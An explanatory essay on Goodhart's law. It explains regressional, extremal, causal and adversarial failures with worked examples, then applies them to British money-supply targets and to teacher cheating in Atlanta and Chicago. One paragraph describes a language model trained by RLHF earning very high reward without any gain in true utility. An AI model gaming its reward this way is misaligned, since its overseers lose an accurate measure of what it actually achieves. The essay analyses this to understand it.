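# Sorting real metric failures into the four Goodhart categories: where the labels overlap, fail and help

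## The four categories and the tests that separate them

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking the thing it stands for once people or machines optimize for the measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975, reprinted in 1984) that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The wording that most people know is later and broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about audit in British universities that drew on a chapter by Keith Hoskin about accountability. Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, in which a government tries to use a relation between economic quantities as a means of control, while Strathern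 was thinking of examinations, which no longer distinguish one student from another once everyone must reach a certain result.

Neither sentence explains why the measure fails, and the reasons differ from case to case. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that at least four separate mechanisms lie behind the law. He named them regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant kept the four names in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), but split three of the categories into subtypes and changed the meaning of one.

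The goal, V, is what someone really wants, and the proxy, U, is what they measure in its place. The regulator is whoever chooses the proxy and acts on it, such as a ministry, a school or a company that trains a model. An agent is any other party whose actions affect U and who may want something other than V. Pressure on U takes two forms, selection and intervention. In selection, the regulator picks among existing options. In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model, for example, the regulator admits only options with U above some threshold. In intervention, somebody acts on the world to raise U. An employer selects by hiring the applicants with the best test scores, and intervenes by coaching the staff for the test.

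### Regressional Goodhart

In the simplest model, U = V + X, where V is the goal and X is noise unrelated to V. An option with a very high U probably has a high V, but it probably has a high X too, because both raise U. So V tends to be lower than U in the options the regulator picks.

Suppose that V and X both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the regulator finds an option with U = 3. Since V and X have the same distribution and contribute to the sum in the same way, the regulator should expect each to be 1.5. In general, the expected goal is U multiplied by Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)), so the shortfall grows as the proxy gets noisier. An error variance of 3, for example, would lower the expected V to 0.75.

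Errors in real measures often vary with the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) works out the case where the goal and the error are normally distributed and dependent. Among options that score above a high threshold m, the expected goal approaches (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) times m, where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. With equal variances, that fraction is one half whatever the covariance. With a = 2 and b = 1, it is two thirds when the error is independent, 0.625 when c = 0.5 and 0.75 when c = −0.5. Positive covariance lowers the fraction in this example because the error then makes up more of a high score.

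Optimizing is still worthwhile, because the expected V rises with every extra unit of U and the option with the highest U remains the best bet. But the proxy becomes worse at ranking the options at the top. In the example with equal variances, U and V correlate at 0.71 across all options and at about 0.31 among those with U above 3. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this pattern benign because the goal keeps growing as the threshold rises, even though the correlation among the options above it goes to zero.

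How benign it is depends on the shape of the error's distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of insurance losses, enormous values are uncommon but much less so than under a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the gap between goal and measure determines whether over-optimizing is useless (the weak law) or harmful (the strong law). Suppose the goal V has a light tail, and the error X is independent of V and has a heavy tail. An enormous value of the measure U then most likely comes from an enormous X and an ordinary V. Mild selection on U raises the expected V, but stronger selection lets it fall back towards the population average.

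The expected goal cannot fall below its overall average if the error is independent of the goal, but it can if the two are dependent. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the goal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and large errors go with small values of the goal. With a shape parameter of 3 and a scale of 1, the expected goal at a threshold of 100 is about 0.0001.

The same divide matters for language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers train these models against a reward that another model has learned from people's judgements, and commonly add a penalty (the KL penalty) for drifting from the original model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that when the error in the reward has a light tail, loosening the penalty still permits arbitrarily high true utility, but when the tail is heavy, a model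 can get very high reward with no gain in utility despite the penalty.

### Extremal Goodhart

In extremal Goodhart, the pressure on U pushes the system into a range where the old relation between U and V no longer holds. Garrabrant's examples come from basketball, where height is a fair proxy for ability. A random seven-foot man is probably a decent player but probably not a professional, which is the regressional shortfall. The extremal example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres. His height came from a pituitary disorder and he needed leg braces to walk, so the usual relation between height and ability did not hold for him.

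Garrabrant's model starts with two positively correlated normal variables, U and V. He discards every point outside a large disc around the origin, as a crude way to represent the limits of what is possible. The regulator draws several points and keeps the one with the highest U. With few draws, the disc hardly matters, and the chosen point tends to have a high V as well. As the number of draws grows without limit, the chosen point approaches the rightmost point of the disc, where U equals the radius and V is zero.

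A worked version makes the turn visible. Take variances of 1, a correlation of 0.8 and a disc of radius 5.

| Proxy U | V expected if there were no disc | Highest V possible inside the disc |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 4.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0 |

The value of V that the correlation predicts stays inside the disc until U reaches about 3.9. Beyond that, V falls as U rises. At these settings, a search needs tens of trillions of draws to be likely to find a point with U above 4.9. A regulator who tests the proxy on a few thousand draws will find nothing wrong with it.

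Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this happens. In model insufficiency, the regulator's formula was always a simplification. For example, someone fits a straight line to data whose curvature is too small to notice, and selection then moves to a region where the curvature is large. In a change of regime, the formula was right for the region where the regulator learned it, but a different process operates elsewhere. In their wind examples, a gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can handle, and the relation between wind speed and height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer.

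Garrabrant reserved the label for failures where conditions are unfamiliar because U is high, and U is high because someone optimized it. In his example, humans evolved a taste for sugar when it was scarce and more of it meant better nourishment, then pursued it until they consumed far more than the ancestral diet ever contained. The label does not cover ordinary generalization problems, such as a predictive model that fails because the population changed for some unrelated reason.

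### Causal Goodhart, in two senses

Causal Goodhart, as Garrabrant defined it in 2017, occurs when the proxy U correlates with the goal V but does not cause it. V may cause U, or a third thing may cause both. In either case, raising U by a route that bypasses V leaves V unchanged. For example, someone who wants to be taller notices that basketball players are tall and starts to practise basketball. Anyone who understands what causes what can avoid this mistake. Garrabrant thought that people usually do avoid it, and he admitted that he could not think of a good example from AI.

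In the 2018 definition, Manheim and Garrabrant class a failure as causal when the regulator's own intervention changes the relation between proxy and goal. For example, a regulator might use a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, but building enough of them in one area changes the wind so much that the model no longer fits. The regulator hasn't mistaken a correlation for a cause, since wind does drive windmills. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the effect requires no uncertainty or misunderstanding of the relations involved.

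The later definition is wider. It covers both the would-be tall person, who raises the proxy directly, and the windmill builder, whom the earlier definition leaves out. These two failures need different remedies. Checking the direction of causation would have saved the would-be tall person from wasted practice, but it would not have helped the windmill builder, who needed to forecast how his own building would affect the wind. A diagnosis of "causal Goodhart" is therefore incomplete until one knows which definition was used.

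Manheim and Garrabrant list three subtypes, according to the point at which the regulator intervenes.

Shared cause intervention acts on something that drives both U and V. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, students sit two tests whose scores correlate, and a teacher trains general test-taking skill, which helps with both. Suppose each score is skill plus independent noise with variance 1, and skill has variance 4 across the class. The scores then correlate at 0.8. If the training reduces the variance of skill to 1, the correlation falls to 0.5. Both scores may well have gone up, but one test is now a worse guide to the other, so further selection on it achieves less. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the overall outcome need not be worse than with no optimization.

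Intermediary intervention changes a variable that links the goal to the proxy. For example, an infection raises body temperature, which raises the thermometer reading. A drug that only lowers body temperature improves the reading without treating the infection. Metric manipulation changes the reading directly, as when someone cools the thermometer under the tap.

Both definitions of causal Goodhart require somebody to intervene. If the regulator has the wrong causal picture but only selects, Manheim and Garrabrant do not count the result as causal. For instance, an overlooked intermediary adds noise, which increases the regressional shortfall, and an overlooked extra cause with an odd distribution can produce an extremal failure.

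### Adversarial Goodhart

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party, an agent that has its own goal, W, and knows that the regulator uses U as a stand-in for V. The agent gains by making high values of U coincide with high values of W. Because V and W compete for the same resources, high values of U then stop coinciding with high values of V. In the basketball example, young players who hope for a professional contract lie about their height. Garrabrant considered adversarial Goodhart the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original remark.

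Manheim and Garrabrant sort these cases into two families. In adversarial misalignment, the agent already has a different goal and acts in anticipation of the regulator's choice. They include here a formal model of Campbell's law, which warns that indicators used for decisions attract corruption. In cobra effects, the regulator creates the motive by attaching an incentive to U. The name comes from a story, which they say may be a legend, about British authorities in colonial India who paid for dead cobras. Some people bred cobras to collect the money, and the country ended up with more cobras than before. Breeding was a way of raising U that the regulator had not considered, which they call the normal cobra effect. They also describe a non-causal cobra effect, in which the agent only selects on U, but hard enough to worsen regressional or extremal errors.

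In each of these cases, the agent does the damage through one of the other three mechanisms. The adversarial label identifies who applied the pressure, and a second label has to describe how the proxy diverged from the goal. When a child who wants to miss school warms the thermometer on a radiator, the case is adversarial because the child knows the parent relies on the reading, and the mechanism is metric manipulation.

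### Tests and remedies

Because the mechanisms differ, a change that removes one kind of failure will leave another in place. This makes the categories testable, at least in principle. Garrabrant explicitly stated the test for causal Goodhart, which is that the failure goes away if one samples cases that happen to have a high U instead of causing U to be high. The tests for the other categories follow from their models.

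| Category | Change that makes the failure vanish | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | None, short of a perfect proxy | Still take the highest U, but discount it; look for a tighter proxy |
| Extremal | Milder pressure on U | Stop short of the extreme, by quantilization or regularization |
| Causal | Sampling cases with high U instead of intervening | Choose among existing options, or establish that U causes V before acting |
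| Adversarial | Absence of the other agent | Keep the proxy secret; no general remedy |

A regulator who knows how U relates to V can correct for regressional error by calculating the expected value of the goal from the score, as in the step from 3 to 1.5 above. A second proxy with an independent error also helps, because the regulator can optimize on one proxy and use the other to estimate how good the chosen option is. People who train statistical models set aside test data for the same reason. This corrects the estimate but does not by itself find a better option.

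Quantilization limits how hard the regulator optimizes. The regulator starts from a distribution of options that is trustworthy on average, keeps the top fraction f by proxy value and picks one of those at random. If the average overestimate across the whole distribution is at most c, the expected overestimate for the pick is at most c/f, because in the worst case all of the error is in the fraction kept. With c = 0.01, picking from the top tenth caps the expected overestimate at 0.1, and picking from the top hundredth raises the cap to 1. The regulator can therefore choose how much risk to accept, provided that a trustworthy distribution exists and someone can estimate c. Regularization, the other proposal, subtracts a penalty for complexity or for distance from known cases.

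Adversarial Goodhart has the weakest remedies. An employer can keep secret which measures count, and this may work until the staff find out. Garrabrant's only other suggestion was choosing a proxy so simple, and optimizing it so hard, that an adversary has no room to influence the result. He said this was not a good plan, and it clearly risks extremal failure.

The tests in the table don't always work in practice. Nobody can rerun a country's monetary policy without the intervention, and Garrabrant conceded that sampling is impossible in many situations. Testing with milder pressure is also ambiguous. A goal that rises and then falls as U increases looks like extremal Goodhart, but a heavy-tailed error produces a similar curve with no change in the underlying relation. If the error varies randomly between measurements, measuring the same option again can tell these two causes apart, because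 a lucky score drops the second time while a score from an extreme region stays high. Repeating the measurement doesn't help if the error is a fixed feature of the option.

Manheim and Garrabrant concede that the forms often occur together. They also say regressional error "cannot be avoided", since any inexact proxy diverges from the goal in the tail. The label is therefore true of every case, and is informative only when the error accounts for most of the shortfall. They also accept that their categories do not match what Goodhart, Campbell or the economist Robert Lucas originally discussed, because none of the three laid out his terms formally.

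### Questions for a real case

Real failures arrive without labels on their variables, and the choice of variables can decide the category. Manheim and Garrabrant give a small example in which a teacher changes students' grades. If the teacher is the regulator, this is metric manipulation and so causal. If the teacher is an agent under a school authority that relies on the grades, the identical act is adversarial. Five questions have to come before the label:

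1. What is the goal? It has to be something that the regulator wanted at the time, and preferably something that an observer can check without using the proxy.
2. What is the proxy, and what evidence tied it to the goal before anyone put pressure on it?
3. Who is the regulator?
4. Who applied the pressure, and did they select among existing options or intervene?
5. Which test makes the failure vanish: sampling instead of intervening, milder pressure, or the absence of any other agent? If more than one does, the case needs more than one label. If none does, the failure may be regressional, or the proxy may have been a poor one before anybody optimized it.

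## British money-supply targets and the Lucas critique

Goodhart formulated his law in 1975, while he was an adviser at the Bank of England. He had in mind a relationship he had helped to estimate between the quantity of money in Britain, national income and interest rates. M1, or narrow money, is the public's notes and coin plus sterling deposits that customers can withdraw on demand. M3, or broad money, adds other deposits, including large ones on which banks pay a market rate of interest. From late 1976 the government's targets used £M3, which leaves out deposits in foreign currency.

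For most of the 1960s the authorities paid little attention to these totals and restrained credit by putting ceilings on bank lending. But Britain borrowed repeatedly from the International Monetary Fund, whose preferred measure of credit rested on the assumption that the demand for money was stable and predictable. In October 1968 the Bank set up a group to test that assumption. According to Needham in *The 1981 Budget*, its members were hostile to the idea at first but came to accept much of it.

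In its simplest form, an equation for the demand for money looks like this:

log M = a + b log Y − c r

M is the quantity of money, Y is national income in current prices and r is an interest rate. People hold more money when they have more to spend, and less when other assets pay better. If a, b and c stay the same, a government can choose the income it wants and calculate the corresponding quantity of money.

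Goodhart and his colleague Andrew Crockett published the group's findings in 1970. They reported that changes in money had consistently come before changes in income, and treated this lead as prima facie evidence of causation. It was weaker evidence than it seemed, because firms that borrow to fund spending they have already planned would produce the same lead.

### How the relation broke

In May 1971 the Bank published a reform called Competition and Credit Control. It ended the lending ceilings and the cartel through which the large banks had fixed their interest rates. From then on the authorities meant to control broad money mainly by changing interest rates.

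A numerical target followed in March 1972. The Chancellor, Anthony Barber, wanted the economy to grow by 5% in real terms, and the Bank's equations implied that M3 would have to grow by 20% to keep interest rates from rising significantly. Officials made 20% the target for 1972/73 but did not publish it. M3 grew by 27%. The next year they aimed for no more than 15%, again in private, and M3 grew by 25%.

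The Prime Minister, Edward Heath, resisted higher interest rates, and a government that will not use its instrument can miss any target, whether or not Goodhart's law applies. But the relation also failed, with M3 rising far faster than the Bank had expected from earlier econometric work.

Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, traces the failure to a variable missing from the equations, the gap between the rate banks charged on loans and the rate they paid on deposits. Under the cartel, this gap had been constant throughout the period the economists studied. A regression cannot estimate the effect of a variable that never changes, so the effect of the gap was hidden in the constant a. After 1971, the banks competed for market share by bidding for deposits while keeping lending rates down, so the gap narrowed and at times turned negative.

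Most large companies had both deposits and an unused overdraft. When the overdraft rate was well above the deposit rate, a company saved money by paying its bills out of deposits. When the rates were close, it could just as well borrow and keep its deposits, so loans and deposits both grew. When the deposit rate was higher, it could profit by borrowing money just to redeposit it, which officials called the merry-go-round. For example, a company that borrowed £1 million at 11% and deposited it with another bank at 12% would earn £10,000 a year, and M3 would rise by £1 million without anyone buying anything.

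A Treasury study from October 1973 found that M3 had risen by £3.7 billion in six months, £1 billion more than forecast, mostly because bank lending had grown faster than expected. The study attributed perhaps a third of the excess to merry-go-round arbitrage. Goodhart still holds that much of the growth was artificial, but he accepts that there was also an unsustainable boom and that monetary conditions fed it.

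One of the Bank's own tools for holding M3 down made the problem worse. When the Bank called for Special Deposits, banks had to place funds with it, which was supposed to leave them with less to lend. But banks that were short of funds bid more for deposits. This narrowed the gap further and gave companies more reason to borrow and redeposit, which helped push M3 up.

M1 is the nearest thing to a control group, since it mostly excluded the large interest-bearing deposits that companies were building up. Goodhart reports that M1 stayed close to the path earlier research had predicted. Hotson, who worked under Goodhart at the Bank, confirms in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (2010) that the Bank's economists found reasonably stable relations for M1 during the 1970s. Two of them concluded in 1977 that there was no obvious simple equation for M3.

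Goodhart had foreseen some of this. In February 1971 he urged his colleagues to concentrate on M1, because the reform would cause large shifts into M3 that meant little for the economy. He also wanted the Bank to consider keeping a power to cap deposit rates. The Bank sent the Treasury a paper that softened his advice about M1 and left out the cap.

### Targets after the breakdown

In November 1973 Heath's government asked for slower monetary growth without higher interest rates. Goodhart proposed a scheme that officials nicknamed the corset. It required banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too quickly to place part of the excess with the Bank of England, interest-free. Goodhart wrote at the time that such direct controls would have "mainly a cosmetic effect", because most borrowers would find credit elsewhere. The Bank used the corset on and off until June 1980. According to Needham,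 lending moved to the banks' overseas branches and to commercial bills, where it no longer counted towards the money supply.

The Labour government that took office in 1974 aimed to keep M3 from growing faster than national income in current prices. High inflation makes this aim easier to meet. In 1975/76 M3 grew by 9% and national income by 26%, so the government met its aim while inflation was around its peak. Officials then calculated that they would probably miss it if they cut inflation to 10%, because national income would grow by only 13% and they expected M3 to grow by 15.4%. The aim was a poor proxy from the start, and the four Goodhart categories aren't needed to explain why.

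Published numerical targets began in July 1976. By then the Bank had lost faith in its equations for broad money, and Hotson stresses that the new targets were not based on any equation or model. Officials wanted the targets to calm the financial markets and restrain public spending. Kit McMahon, a director of the Bank, wrote that a public target would put "a tighter rope round the Chancellor's neck." Margaret Thatcher's government kept £M3 as the target measure but made it a means of controlling inflation again. In March 1980 it published target ranges that declined over four years and promised that controlling the money supply would bring inflation down.

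The table gives some of the results. Outcomes up to 1979 come from Needham, and later ones from ministers' answers in Hansard (1991) and Hansard (1987), the record of parliamentary proceedings. The 1980s outcomes cover financial years, which do not always match the target period.

| Year | Measure | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972/73 | M3 | 20%, unpublished | 27% |
| 1973/74 | M3 | At most 15%, unpublished | 25% |
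| 1976/77 | £M3 | 9–13% | 8% |
| 1977/78 | £M3 | 9–13% | 16% |
| 1978/79 | £M3 | 8–12% | 11% |
| 1980/81 | £M3 | 7–11% | 17.9% |
| 1981/82 | £M3 | 6–10% | 14.7% |
| 1986/87 | £M3 | 11–15% | 19% |

According to Monetary Frameworks, a classification of countries' monetary systems, Britain missed its money-supply targets in six of the eleven years from 1976/77 to 1986/87. The government set no target for broad money in 1987/88.

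The table shows whether the authorities controlled the proxy, but not whether the proxy still tracked the goal. The early 1970s do not settle that second question. Inflation rose above 25% after the surge in M3, which monetarists took as proof that they were right, but Goodhart leaves open how much of that inflation came from money and how much from oil prices and wage indexation. The early 1980s are better evidence, because £M3 again overshot its range by a wide margin but no rise in inflation followed. In the recession of 1979–80, output fell by 5.9% and manufacturing output by 15%, so monetary policy was severe even though £M3 made it look lax. Some of the overshoot came from the end of the corset, as lending that had gone elsewhere returned to the banks. £M3 grew by 5% in July 1980 alone.

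### Lucas's argument

The American economist Robert Lucas made a more general argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists at the time commonly forecast the effect of a policy by fitting equations to past data, then changing the policy variable and keeping the fitted coefficients the same. Lucas objected that the coefficients summarize people's decisions, which depend partly on what people expect the government to do. The coefficients therefore depend on the policy rule. In Lucas's words, "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models."

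The standard example is the Phillips curve, the historical tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Suppose that inflation lowers unemployment only when it takes people by surprise:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose inflation has varied around 2% for years, and everyone expects 2%. An economist fits a line to the data from these years and finds that unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation, with both in percent. The line fits well, so a government that wants 3% unemployment concludes that it should aim for 6% inflation.

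| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment according to the fitted line | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 1 | 3 |

The policy works until people come to expect 6% inflation. Unemployment then returns to 5%, and the government needs 10% inflation to get it back down to 3%. The slope of 0.5 was right, but the constant rose from 6 to 8 because it included half of expected inflation. Nobody could have seen this in the old data because expectations never changed in it.

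The gap between lending and deposit rates played the same role in the British equations. It was constant under the old regime, so its effect was included in a, which then moved when the regime changed. The Bank's paper to the Treasury contains a clear example of the reasoning that Lucas attacked. Goodhart and Crockett had found that lending ceilings had no significant effect on M3, so the Bank suggested that removing them would have little effect either. Goodhart now comments that this might have been true if the cartel had not ended at the same time.

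The British case differs from Lucas's argument, in which people change their behaviour because they expect something different from the government. A company treasurer in 1973 needed no view about future policy. He used the cheaper source of funds, as he always had, and the reform changed which source was cheaper.

Lucas's remedy was to model people's decisions from their preferences and constraints, then use the model to work out how they would decide under the new policy. With such a model, the Bank could have predicted the direction of the change in M3 but not its size, because there were no British data from a time when the gap had moved. The Bank did look for evidence abroad, where Goodhart's colleague Bill White studied what had happened in Canada after a similar reform in 1967.

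### Which category fits

Causal Goodhart in the 2018 sense fits best, because the authorities' own actions changed the relation between money and income. The corset also fits the narrower 2017 definition, because it lowered M3 while leaving much of the lending in place, as its designer knew.

But pressure on M3 caused only part of the damage in 1972 and 1973. The Bank had wanted to end the ceilings and the cartel for other reasons, mainly that they stifled competition. If it had freed the banks with no interest in M3, the gap could still have narrowed and the equation failed. The Lucas critique covers that failure because it applies to any change of policy. Goodhart's law requires somebody to put pressure on the measure, and the clearest pressure came from the calls for Special Deposits.

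The failure was also partly extremal. M3 had never grown by 20% in a year, so the March 1972 target took the equation outside the range of the data the Bank had used to estimate it. The change in the gap is harder to call extremal. It was a change of regime, but it came mainly from the end of the cartel, and Garrabrant's label applies only when pressure on the proxy causes the change.

A text written in the first person as Goodhart suggests a regressional element too, though it deserves some caution because the blog that reposted it as *Goodhart's law* (2018) didn't name the original source. It says that each country chose as its target the monetary measure that had so far had the most stable relation with income, and that the chosen measures then broke down worst. Chance probably contributed to the stability of the measures chosen this way, so some deterioration would follow even if nobody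 reacted to the target. This explanation fits Britain less well, because Goodhart's 2014 account indicates that M3 had the advantage of already being the official index and that M1 lacked adequate monthly figures.

The adversarial label is contested. Garrabrant thought adversarial Goodhart was the main mechanism behind the original remark, and the banks and their customers did have their own goals. However, the definition also requires the agent to know that the regulator relies on the proxy. The authorities kept the target for 1972/73 secret from all but a handful of ministers and officials, and the relation still broke. Treasurers who used the merry-go-round wanted the interest, and they would have done the same if nobody had measured M3.

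Under the corset, the Bank published the thresholds above which it would penalize a bank, so the banks knew which figure to hold down. This fits the cobra effect because the penalty gave them a motive to move business to where it wouldn't be counted. The same banks were therefore close to being adversaries by 1974, although they had not been adversaries in 1972 and were pursuing profit in both years.

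Goodhart's own descriptions do not settle which kind he meant. The reposted text says that people under a new control will usually have an incentive to adjust their behaviour to meet the target, and it mentions regulated firms that manipulate the outcome. That supports Garrabrant's reading. But the same text calls the law a throwaway line based on limited observation, and the 2014 account of the gap describes no manipulation of M3 by anyone outside government. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) treats Goodhart's point as a structural breakdown that occurs when rules change, and contrasts it with Campbell's concern about people who exploit a metric. This is consistent with Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 warning that their categories do not match the original formulations. The structural reading has better evidence for the events of 1971 to 1973.

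The case also doesn't fit the assumption of a single regulator with a single goal very well. McMahon wanted a target to restrain the Chancellor, who nominally set it. Later ministers had reasons to make the target easier to meet. When Thatcher's first Chancellor, Geoffrey Howe, lowered the range to 7–11% in June 1979, he applied it only from that month, which excluded the rapid growth of the previous two months. In November he "rolled forward" the range to October 1980 (Hansard, 1979). According to the reposted text, authorities who have set a target often change their own behaviour so that they can claim success. This is the regulator fooling itself if the regulator is the whole government, but if the regulator is the public or the financial markets, ministers are the adversarial agents.

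The four categories have no separate place for people who adapt to a policy without hostility and without knowing the proxy. The 2018 version of causal Goodhart includes them, but the usual remedies for causal failures do not help much. To foresee the merry-go-round, the Bank needed to predict how treasurers would respond to a new pattern of interest rates, which it could not have done by establishing that money affects income.

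### Performative prediction

Researchers in machine learning have since built a general theory of this kind of response. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt study models whose use changes the data they are supposed to predict. For instance, a bank charges higher interest to borrowers it predicts are likely to default, and the higher interest makes default more likely.

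Ordinary statistical learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and his co-authors replace it with D(θ), a distribution that depends on the parameters θ of the model in use. They define two properties, and a model can have one without the other. A performatively stable model has the lowest error on the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on those data leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when every model is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

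Their main result concerns repeated retraining, in which someone deploys a model, collects the new data, fits the model again and redeploys it. For suitably smooth and strongly convex loss functions, this process converges to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model. Let ε be the most the distribution can move per unit of change in the model's parameters θ, γ the strength of the loss function's curvature and β its smoothness. Retraining converges if ε is less than γ/β, and can fail to converge otherwise.

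The earlier Phillips curve example illustrates both outcomes. The government believes that unemployment = a − 0.5 × inflation, chooses the inflation rate that should bring unemployment to 3%, and re-estimates a once expectations have adjusted. If expected inflation moves only halfway from 2% to the new rate, the estimates of a are 6, 7, 7.5, 7.75 and so on towards 8, and inflation climbs from 6% towards 10%. If expectations adjust fully, the estimates are 6, 8, 10, 12 and so on without limit, and each round adds 4 percentage points to inflation. With squared error as the loss function, γ/β is 1. The value of ε is 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second, so only the first meets the condition for convergence.

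When expectations adjust halfway, the government ends up with an accurate model and 10% inflation. Stability means that the model predicts well under the conditions it has helped to create, but the loss function doesn't measure whether those conditions are desirable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make a related point in a 2023 survey of the field, where they explain that a powerful predictor can reduce its error by learning, which means fitting the existing pattern better, or by steering, which means moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

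The theory does not depend on why people respond. D(θ) can describe applicants who study a scoring rule to beat it, or a treasurer who has never heard of M3. This makes the theory a good formal account of adaptation without hostility, but the mathematics alone cannot separate causal from adversarial Goodhart. That requires finding out what the people involved knew and wanted.

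## Altered test scores in schools and Campbell's law

In the Atlanta public schools, investigators could ask people what they had known and wanted, and 82 educators confessed to cheating on the state's Criterion-Referenced Competency Test (CRCT). Georgia's students took this multiple-choice exam every year in grades 1 to 8, and its results helped decide whether a school had made the yearly progress that federal law required.

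The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported improbable gains at one Atlanta school in December 2008 and suspicious score changes at a dozen schools the following year. In 2010 the governor appointed three special investigators. Wilson, Bowers and Hyde, in *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools* (2011), reported cheating on the 2009 test in 44 of the 56 schools they examined, and identified 178 educators as involved. According to the Office of Governor Nathan Deal's *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (2011), the 178 included 38 principals who either took part or should have known. In 2015 a court convicted 11 defendants of racketeering and other charges (Tagami, 2015).

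### Targets that rose every year

Beverly Hall, who became superintendent in 1999, introduced annual targets for every school and grade, based mainly on CRCT results. For example, a school might have to raise the share of students who exceeded the state standard in maths by 3% and cut the share who fell short of it by 2%. Schools with low scores had to improve more than schools with high ones.

Employees at a school that met 70% of its targets each earned a bonus of $50 to $2,000. Principals who missed the targets for three years could expect to lose their jobs, and Hall replaced 90% of the district's principals during her tenure. Wilson and colleagues concluded that the bonuses gave people little reason to cheat, and that fear of dismissal and public ridicule gave them much more. One principal made a teacher crawl under a table at a staff meeting because her students had scored badly.

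The district based each target on the previous year's result, which belonged to a different group of students. Suppose that 55% of a school's fourth graders normally pass, but a strong class reaches 60%. If the next target is 63%, it is only three points above the last result, but an ordinary class has to beat the school's normal result by eight points. This is a regressional error in the target, because the district treated a lucky result as a lasting gain.

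Cheating raised the targets in the same way. If targets rise by three points a year and students learn no more than before, a school that cheats to meet them must add three false points in the first year and 15 in the fifth. The investigators found this pattern in Atlanta, where each year's false scores became the next year's starting point.

### Erasures and monitors

After the test, teachers and administrators erased wrong answers and filled in the right ones, sometimes at weekend gatherings. Some made transparent answer sheets to speed up the work. During the test, teachers pointed to answers, stressed the right one while reading questions aloud, or sat weak students where they could copy from strong ones. At Parks Middle School, a teacher slit the plastic around the test booklets with a razor blade, photocopied the booklets and resealed the plastic with a lighter. The share of Parks eighth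 graders who met the maths standard rose from 24% to 86% in one year.

Georgia's test contractor used scanners that could detect erasures to count the answers changed from wrong to right. It flagged any class whose count was more than three standard deviations above the state average. In 52 of Atlanta's 90 elementary and middle schools, it flagged more than a fifth of the classes. Only 54 of about 1,800 schools in the rest of the state exceeded that share.

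The investigators put the odds of a flag arising by chance at 1 in 370. That figure depends on the assumed distribution of erasures and does not rule out an innocent cause that affects a whole class, such as a teacher telling everyone to check their work. The drop in flagged classes at Parks in 2010 is better evidence. By then the scandal was public, and the state sent monitors to some of the schools. The share of classes flagged at Parks fell from 89.5% to 4%.

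The district had moved one principal, whom the investigators linked to organized cheating at Cook Elementary, to the BEST Academy, which had no monitors. The share of flagged classes at BEST rose from 3.9% to 19.4%. At Cook, which now had monitors and a different principal, it fell from 40.7% to 5%. Several principals said that students had become afraid to erase, but that fear cannot explain the rise at BEST, although two schools are a small sample.

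### How common cheating was in Chicago

The Atlanta case shows how bad cheating can get in one district, but not how common it is in districts where nobody has confessed. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4–5% of Chicago's elementary school classrooms each year. Jacob and Levitt had no erasure data, so they looked for two other signs of cheating in students' answers from 1993 to 2000.

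The first sign is a large gain in scores that disappears the next year. Jacob and Levitt ranked each classroom's average gain from 0 to 1 and calculated

SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class whose gain ranks 0.95 this year and 0.05 the next gets 1.81. If a good teacher produces the same first-year gain and the students then progress at an average rate, the ranks are 0.95 and 0.5, and the class gets 1.15.

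The second sign is a suspicious pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt combined four measures of this, including unlikely blocks of identical answers and a tendency to miss easy questions while getting hard ones right. In most classrooms the two signs were only weakly related. But among the classrooms with the most suspicious answers, large temporary gains were far more common than this weak relation would predict. They counted the excess as cheating and estimated that it occurred in 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms, depending on the cutoff for each sign.

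The method misses many cheating teachers but rarely flags honest ones. In simulations, it caught fewer than 60% of cases in which a teacher corrected six answers for half the class. It wrongly flagged a good teacher who raised scores by the same amount only 2% of the time.

In spring 2002, the district let them check the method by retesting more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that ruled out cheating. The table gives average gains since spring 2001, in the test's standard score units.

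| Classrooms | Reading, official test | Reading, retest | Maths, official test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| No large gains, suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

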